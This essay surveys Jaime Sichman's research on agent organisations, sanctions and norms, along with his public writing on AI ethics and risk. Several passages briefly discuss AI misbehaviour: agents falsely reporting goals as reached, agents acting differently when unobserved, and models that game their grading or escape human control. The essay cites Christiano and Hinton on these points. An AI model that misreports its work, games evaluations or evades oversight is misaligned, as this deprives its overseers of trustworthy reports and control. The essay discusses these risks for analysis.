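Maia and Sichman gave the example of robots that collect rubbish and deliver post in an office building. After an earthquake, they have to fight fires instead. A central system could detect the emergency and switch all the robots to a new organisation, but a designer would have to prepare one in advance for each kind of emergency. With state-goals, agents can notice the change and adapt their plans while the organisation's rules stay the same. Fixed plans are still useful when a good method already exists, because they save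 agents the time of working one out.

The proposal only partly removes the need for central judgement, because somebody has to decide which robots get management roles and the organisation has to choose the right type of goal for each situation. A robot in an operational role cannot improvise if its fixed route is blocked. Maia and Sichman planned to compare organisations with and without adjustable autonomy in a changing environment that agents can only partly observe, and named the Mars contest as a candidate. They developed the representation further in a 2020 journal article, *Representing planning autonomy in agent organizational models*.

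In the same paper, Maia and Sichman also noted that MOISE treated a goal as a checkpoint, so an agent could report it as reached when it was not, and two agents could understand the same goal differently. They therefore built on earlier work that ties each goal to a concrete state of the world. This gives the agents a common meaning for the goal and, if that state can be observed, a way to check an agent's report.

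### What happens when an agent breaks a norm

MOISE+ specifies duties but not what should follow if an agent neglects them. *Multi-Agent Organizational Model for eContracting* extended the model with sanctions for electronic contracts. Sichman, Luis Gustavo Nardin and four other researchers studied sanctions more generally in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser et al., 2016). They defined a sanction as a negative or positive reaction to a violation of an expectation or to compliance with one, so a reward is also a sanction. Their case was renewable energy trading, where independent parties interact through technical equipment.

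They classified sanctions along six dimensions:

| Dimension | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the sanction is meant to punish, reward, enable, guide or incapacitate |
| Issuer | Whether it comes from a formal or an informal source |
| Locus | Whether agents direct it at themselves or at somebody else |
| Mode | Whether it works directly or by an indirect route |
| Polarity | Whether the reaction is positive or negative |
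| Discernability | Whether it can be noticed or not |

This gives 160 combinations, though some make little sense, such as a positive punishment. The classification is useful because two reactions to the same breach can work in very different ways. An offender notices a formal fine from an authority, but may learn of informal gossip only when others stop cooperating.

The process for applying sanctions is divided into five capabilities, which different agents can have. A detector notices when an agent complies with or violates a norm. An evaluator looks up the possible sanctions and chooses among them, or decides to do nothing. An executor carries out the decision, but may refuse for lack of resources or out of self-interest. A controller observes whether the sanction worked, and a legislator can change the norms and sanctions in response. A data store called De Jure contains the rules, and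 another called De Facto records decisions, actions and outcomes.

de Lima, Nardin and Sichman (2018), in *Gavel*, turned this design into software and compared evaluators to judges and executors to police officers. They demonstrated it with a public goods game. In each round, agents decide whether to put a fixed number of tokens into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a benefit factor and divides it equally among the group, including those who gave nothing. In a group of five with a factor of three, for example, an agent that contributes ten tokens gets only six of them back through its own share. It would do better to keep them, although everyone gains if everyone contributes.

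Some agents always contribute, some never do, and neither of these types punishes anyone. "Nice" agents always contribute and may sanction free-riders when they detect too many in their group. "Mean" agents respond to the same situation by free-riding themselves, and may sanction others as well. An agent judges another by a weighted average of its own experience and the reports it has received:

R = W × E + (1 − W) × I

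Here E is the share of good personal experiences, I is the average reported reputation and W is the weight of personal experience. If R falls below a threshold, the agent treats the other as a free-rider. It can then punish the offender, which uses some of its own resources, or gossip about the offender's bad reputation. The agent chooses between these at random under one strategy, while under another it draws a number between 0 and 1, punishes if the offender's reputation is lower than that number, and gossips otherwise. With the second strategy, an offender with a reputation of 0.2 faces punishment in 80 per cent of cases and gossip in 20 per cent, as long as the agent responding has enough resources to punish and messages left for the round.

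Agents in this design never lie and punish only actual defectors, so it leaves out false accusations. The thesis relies on a similar assumption of sincerity, but the assumption matters more here because an agent that could spread false reports could use the sanctioning system against a rival. The controller's task is also harder than it appears in the scheme, because an agent that complies after a fine may have done so for another reason.

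Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) developed this line of research without Sichman in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, though Hübner and Boissier were co-authors. They extended a programming language for norms so that a designer can write sanctions separately and attach them to a norm. In their example, Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails, the system creates a fine of 20, unless she is in an emergency. A further condition multiplies the fine by ten. Bob, the enforcer, is also subject to a norm. He has two seconds to impose the fine of 200 and faces removal from the system if he fails.

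### Manufacturing and supply chains

Yan and colleagues applied their language to a production automation system, aiming to make the agents' decisions more robust. NAIMAN, a French–Brazilian project, also studies the use of norms to regulate automated manufacturing. In a factory, regimentation suits a rule whose violation could injure someone, but agents may need to break a rule about the order of jobs when a machine fails.

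Sichman has also studied norms among agents that learn by trial and error. In 2022, he published a paper with Rafael Cheang and Anarosa Brandão on central norm enforcement in settings where the agents' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Agents that learn by trial and error can respond to a sanction without reasoning about a written duty, because a penalty can change what they learn to do.

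His recent work on supply chains relies on negotiation. *Applying Multi-Agent Negotiation to Solve the Production Routing Problem With Privacy Preserving* (Biasoto, de Carvalho and Sichman, 2024) addresses the problem of coordinating production, stocks and delivery routes. A cheap production schedule may require expensive deliveries, so solving each part separately can give a poor overall result. A central program could plan everything together, but the companies would have to hand over information they may want to keep private.

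Luiza Biasoto's master's project with Sichman combines optimisation agents with agents based on beliefs, desires and intentions, a common design in which a program stores what it treats as true, its goals and the actions it has committed to. The optimisation agents search for good plans, and negotiation coordinates decisions between parties that do not share all their data.

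## Public writing on AI risk and ethics in Brazil

Sichman's fullest public statement on the risks and ethics of AI is *Inteligência Artificial e sociedade* (Sichman, 2021), an article for general readers in *Estudos Avançados*, the journal of USP's Institute of Advanced Studies. The article explains how AI differs from ordinary computing and what could go wrong if the people who build, use and regulate AI do not discuss it properly. Sichman draws on his own research on agents to explain autonomy and takes most of the ethical framework from other researchers, whom he credits.

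Sichman describes AI by its aim rather than by a definition. Following a 1991 textbook by Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight, he says the aim is to build systems for tasks that people currently do better than machines or that have no workable conventional algorithm. He objects to phrases such as "company X's AI" and prefers "a system from company X that uses AI techniques", though he admits this is less catchy.

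Sichman uses a risotto recipe as an example of an algorithm, since anyone who follows it exactly gets a risotto. There is no such recipe for finding the best holiday package, because the flights, hotels and dates affect one another and several answers may be good. Trying every combination takes too long. Sichman imagines a route through eight intermediate cities, each with ten onward connections, and a computer that checks a thousand routes per second. He estimates that the search would take hundreds of days. His figures give about a billion routes and less than two weeks, but each further city multiplies the time by ten, so checking every route still soon becomes impractical.

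### Four meanings of autonomy

Sichman had distinguished four meanings of "autonomous" in his 1995 thesis, and he returns to them in the article:

| Autonomy with respect to | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Design | The agent exists independently of other agents |
| Environment | The agent works in a changing world that it perceives imperfectly and controls only in part |
| Its own goals | The agent can reach its goals alone and cooperates only if this improves its performance |
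| Motivations | The agent is free to choose whether to cooperate or adopt another agent's goals |

A program can be autonomous in any of the first three ways and still do whatever its user asks. For example, a robot can find its way across rubble, an uncertain environment, while obeying every order. An agent with autonomy of motivation, however, may decline a request, which is the non-benevolence assumption of the thesis. Sichman thinks this meaning of autonomy provokes the most discussion about present and future uses of AI, and he asks how much of it people should want in a device.

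His answer depends on the device. A robot vacuum cleaner can reasonably decide which part of the floor to clean first. An agent that books travel should perhaps suggest options, but wait for the user's confirmation before buying anything. These examples concern how much an agent may do without asking. They do not quite illustrate autonomy of motivation, since neither machine refuses to help or pursues a goal of its own. The likely reason for treating them differently is how serious a mistake would be. The vacuum cleaner can go back over a missed corner, but the traveller may be unable to get a refund.

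Sichman also quotes the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, with whom he has edited several volumes of conference proceedings. In her 2019 book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that no system is autonomous in all situations and for all tasks. In her account, autonomy results from how a system interacts with its task, context and environment, and designers have to build it in. On this view, someone has to decide how much freedom the travel agent gets for each kind of purchase.

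### Autonomy that grows with trust

Sichman bases his approach to that decision on a 2000 paper by Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi. They proposed giving agents different degrees of autonomy according to how far their past behaviour justifies trust. Sichman compares this to a professor supervising a student, who explains the experimental procedures in detail at first but may let the student plan some of the work after several successful projects. Sichman cites his own research with Maia on planning autonomy as an example of such delegation between agents.

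For the travel agent, this could mean letting it buy cheap train tickets without asking after a few months of good suggestions, and expensive flights only much later. But a good record is mainly evidence about the kind of task it covers. A user learns little from fifty correct domestic bookings about whether the agent will notice that a stopover abroad requires a transit visa. The method also relies on the agent behaving the same way whether or not anybody is checking, which is a strong assumption for an agent with autonomy of motivation.

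Sichman then considers organisations in which people and machines work together. Eric Trist, Ken Bamforth and Fred Emery of the Tavistock Institute in London developed the idea of a sociotechnical system by studying English coal miners. They wanted work arrangements to produce good results for both the people and the technology, whereas under conventional methods people were expected to adapt to the machines. Sichman gives call centres and banking services as modern examples. In most of them, he wrote in 2021, the technology gives people information and people decide, and a customer can sometimes appeal against a wrong decision. With AI, the technical part may make some of the decisions itself. Sichman argues that such systems then need other properties of human interaction, though he regards the change as neither good nor bad in itself.

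### What he adopts from Dignum

The properties he has in mind come largely from Dignum's book, which calls for ethics at three points. During the design process, teams should anticipate what a system may do to individuals and societies. The system itself should be able to reason about ethical questions. To govern the conduct of designers and developers, Dignum wants the kind of regulation and certification that other professions already have.

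She proposes three principles for the design process, under the acronym ART. Accountability requires a system to explain and justify its decisions to its users and others who deal with it. Responsibility concerns the people involved, and requires a way to link the system's decisions to how those people used data and to their other actions. Transparency means that others can inspect and reproduce how the system reaches decisions and find out where its data came from.

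If a bank's program refuses a loan, for example, accountability requires a reason that the applicant can understand. Transparency lets an auditor check whether that was the real reason, and responsibility identifies who has to correct a mistake. A plausible but false reason would meet the first requirement, so accountability in this sense is worth little without transparency. Sichman calls transparency a necessary condition for agents to argue for and explain their decisions. He notes that deep learning makes this hard, because users understand little about a model's internal parameters and their values.

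Ethics in behaviour is closest to Sichman's own research. Human societies use norms to make interaction easier, and many of these norms reflect moral values. He points out that researchers in the COIN workshops had been working on norms for agents for years, and cites three approaches:

- Ana Bazzan and colleagues gave agents moral sentiments in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate.
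- Nicolas Cointe and colleagues designed agents that can judge the ethics of their own behaviour and that of others.
- His work with Nardin on sanctions deals with what should happen after an agent departs from expected behaviour.

Sichman does not say whose values the agents should have when people disagree, or how a designer should settle a conflict between two norms. These omissions are understandable in a short introduction, but the two questions are a large part of why the second of Dignum's three points is difficult.

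### Five risks

The article's list of risks comes from a 2015 paper by two American computer scientists, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz. They begin with bugs, which all software has, and argue that AI systems need the kind of testing engineers give to autopilots and spacecraft controls. They then discuss cyberattacks, including those that manipulate a system's training data or built-in preferences.

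The third risk takes its name from the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. A system that carries out commands literally may do something its user never wanted, so it has to consider what the person means and whether most people would find the request reasonable. The fourth is shared autonomy, where control has to pass quickly between a person and a machine. A driver who has not been watching the road may have only seconds to take over from an automated car. The last is the effect of AI on jobs and the wider economy, including whether most people benefit from higher productivity.

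Sichman thinks the last three deserve the most attention because they are more specific to AI. This is a reason for AI researchers to study them, but it doesn't make them more likely or more harmful than the other two. The distinction is also less clear than he suggests. Conventional programs have no training data for an attacker to poison, so part of the security risk is specific to machine learning. Testing is different too, since an engineer can check an autopilot against a written specification, but nobody can fully specify what counts as a reasonable reply to any request.

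### The argument about killer robots

Between his account of AI's successes and this list, Sichman repeats an argument from *É possível a máquina superar o ser humano?* (Sichman, Cozman and Pinhanez, 2016), an article in the university's newspaper, *Jornal da USP*. Its title translates as "Is it possible for the machine to surpass the human being?" Fabio Cozman and Claudio Pinhanez were both heading USP's Center for Artificial Intelligence by 2021. The three argued that nobody could build robots that wipe out humanity with existing technology, for reasons of energy:

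1. A computer with the processing capacity of a human brain would have to be at least a thousand times faster than the fastest computer of the time.
2. In silicon, the basis of computing for the coming decades, such a machine would consume as much energy as hydroelectric plants produce and need the air conditioning of a skyscraper.
3. A robot could hardly generate that much energy or get rid of the heat.

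The second step was reasonable in 2016. China's Sunway TaihuLight, which became the world's fastest computer in June of that year, performed about 93 quadrillion calculations per second and used about 15 megawatts. A machine a thousand times faster with the same efficiency would have needed 15 gigawatts, slightly more than the capacity of the Itaipu dam.

Hardware has since become much more efficient. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that led the world ranking in late 2025, is only about twenty times faster than Sunway TaihuLight on the standard test. But AI systems can use less precise arithmetic, and manufacturers build special chips for it. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10²⁰ such calculations per second. This is roughly the thousandfold increase that the three authors had in mind, although the two kinds of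 calculation are not strictly comparable. The chips draw about 70 megawatts, or perhaps twice that with cooling and other equipment. This is around one per cent of the 2016 extrapolation, but still far too much for a robot to carry.

The first step is more doubtful, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to match a brain. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ calculations per second would be enough, given the right software. An H100 has about that peak speed and draws about 700 watts, less than an electric kettle. If Carlsmith is right, the energy argument fails even for a robot that carries its own computer. If the figure is closer to 10²⁰, the argument still holds for such a robot.

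In either case, it limits only what one robot can carry. A robot can receive instructions over a network from a computer in a building with its own power supply and cooling, and a program that moves money or breaks into other computers needs no robot at all. The 2016 article itself mentions military drones and programs that control large investments on stock exchanges. The programs have no bodies, and a drone can kill people with far less computing power than a brain. Sichman and his co-authors were replying to a popular image of robots exterminating humanity. Their argument had some force against that image, but it does not show that AI in general cannot escape human control.

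This possibility worries some prominent researchers. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned that AI systems could take control away from people. One concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they may learn to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, has warned that AI may become more intelligent than people and that nobody knows how to keep such a system under control. Both warnings may prove wrong, but the energy needs of robots are no reason to doubt them, because neither man's concern depends on robots.

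Sichman's own article ends with a warning much closer to theirs. He quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in *Science* in 1960 about machines whose operation people cannot effectively interfere with. Wiener argued that anyone who uses such a machine had better be quite sure that the purpose put into it is the one they really want. A model that learns to get high scores without doing the work has acquired the wrong purpose in this sense. Wiener's warning does not depend on the machine's size or power supply, so it applies to a program in a data centre as much as to a robot. Sichman does not discuss how this fits with the passage from 2016. The two are compatible if that passage concerns only robots that carry their own computers, but a reader could easily take it as a more general reassurance.

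### Explanation, privacy and biased data

Two years later, Sichman spoke about more immediate concerns in an interview for the university's radio station and newspaper. Ueno (2023), in *“Machine learning” pode ser aplicado até mesmo na medicina*, reported on a USP algorithm that helps doctors diagnose bone marrow failure, a rare disease with few specialists. Sichman, who provided the general background, expected machine learning to have a growing social impact, and mentioned self-driving cars and facial recognition on phones and at building entrances. He said that many academics were therefore working not only on accuracy but also on systems that explain their results to users, protect data privacy and learn from data broad enough to avoid bias.

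Sichman knew about building entrances from his own work. *Impersonation fraud detection on building access control systems* (Silva and Sichman, 2022) presents a method that searches for unusual social behaviour and movements to detect people using someone else's identity. Such a method may make a building safer, but it requires records of where people go and with whom, so the privacy concern from the interview also applies to it.

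The other interviewee, Rodrigo Calado, a professor of medicine who worked on the bone marrow project, raised the question of responsibility. He said that the algorithm still gets some diagnoses wrong and that it is unclear whether the doctor or whoever manages the software is to blame. Dignum's principle of responsibility addresses this problem, but it requires only that somebody be answerable, without specifying who.

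### A detector for unlawful clauses

Sichman also helped to develop an AI program that looks for clauses in online terms of service that may violate Brazilian consumer law. Users cannot negotiate these contracts and rarely read them, so a company can include an unfair clause with little risk that anyone will object. *Detection of Potentially Non-compliant Clauses in Online ToS in Portuguese* (Tocchini et al., 2024) describes the program. Sichman was one of eight authors, most of them connected with Lawgorithm, an institute for research on AI and law.

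*Predicting potentially abusive clauses in Chilean terms of services* (Löffler, Martínez Freile and Rey Pizarro, 2025) describes how the group turned consumer law into an annotation guide with ten categories of clause and three levels of compliance, then applied it to the terms of 59 services. The program is meant to detect potentially unlawful clauses and assign them to the right category. Its classifier is a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes of examples. It represents each clause mainly by the words that occur in it.

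Tocchini and colleagues report results similar to those of the first studies in English. They modelled their work mainly on CLAUDETTE, a European project that used 50 English-language contracts and reached an F1 score of 0.769 with the same type of classifier. F1 combines the share of flagged clauses that are problematic with the share of problematic clauses that the program finds, and a perfect score is 1. The Portuguese-language detector therefore presumably scored close to 0.77, which is high enough to help direct a lawyer's attention but too low for use without human review.

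Privacy policies proved harder to classify in a companion study, *Classifying Potentially Non-compliant Portuguese Language Sentences Concerning Privacy Policies* (Tocchini, Rocha and colleagues, 2024), which divided the requirements of Brazil's data protection law into 27 categories. Its data set, the *Claudinha Data Protection Law (LGPD) Corpus*, contains 6,341 distinct passages from the policies of 75 companies. About 22 per cent of these may conflict with the law. A program that flagged every passage would have an F1 score of about 0.36, and a support vector machine did no better. BERTimbau, a language model trained on Portuguese that takes context into account, did about 42 per cent better than the support vector machine.

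The labels may be part of the problem. The group trained five law students to annotate the passages and planned to have several label each one, but two left and the rest had to work alone. In an early sample of 266 clauses, the annotators had agreed less often than they would have by chance. If people trained with the same guide disagree this much, a program's score partly measures how well it imitates one student's reading of the law. Tocchini and colleagues acknowledged that this may have biased the data and planned to use more annotators per sentence in future.

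Both studies call the clauses "potentially" non-compliant for good reason. Löffler and colleagues, who built a similar data set for Chile, point out that only the courts can establish that a clause is abusive, not software, a lawyer or the consumer agency. Leaving that decision to the courts makes sense in Brazil too. In the terms of Sichman's work on sanctions, the program is only a detector, and people still have to evaluate what it finds and decide on the consequences.

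### National policy

The 2021 article does not discuss Brazil's national AI strategy, which the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation issued in April 2021, after the journal had accepted the text. Sichman does not appear to have commented publicly on the strategy, the later national AI plan or the main bill to regulate AI.

The strategy sets out general aims for research, training, regulation and the use of AI in business and government. In July 2024, the government presented the plan for 2024 to 2028, with a proposed budget of about 23 billion reais for computing infrastructure, training, public services and business innovation. Bill 2338/2023 would impose stricter duties on riskier AI systems, ban some uses and give rights to people affected by automated decisions. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.
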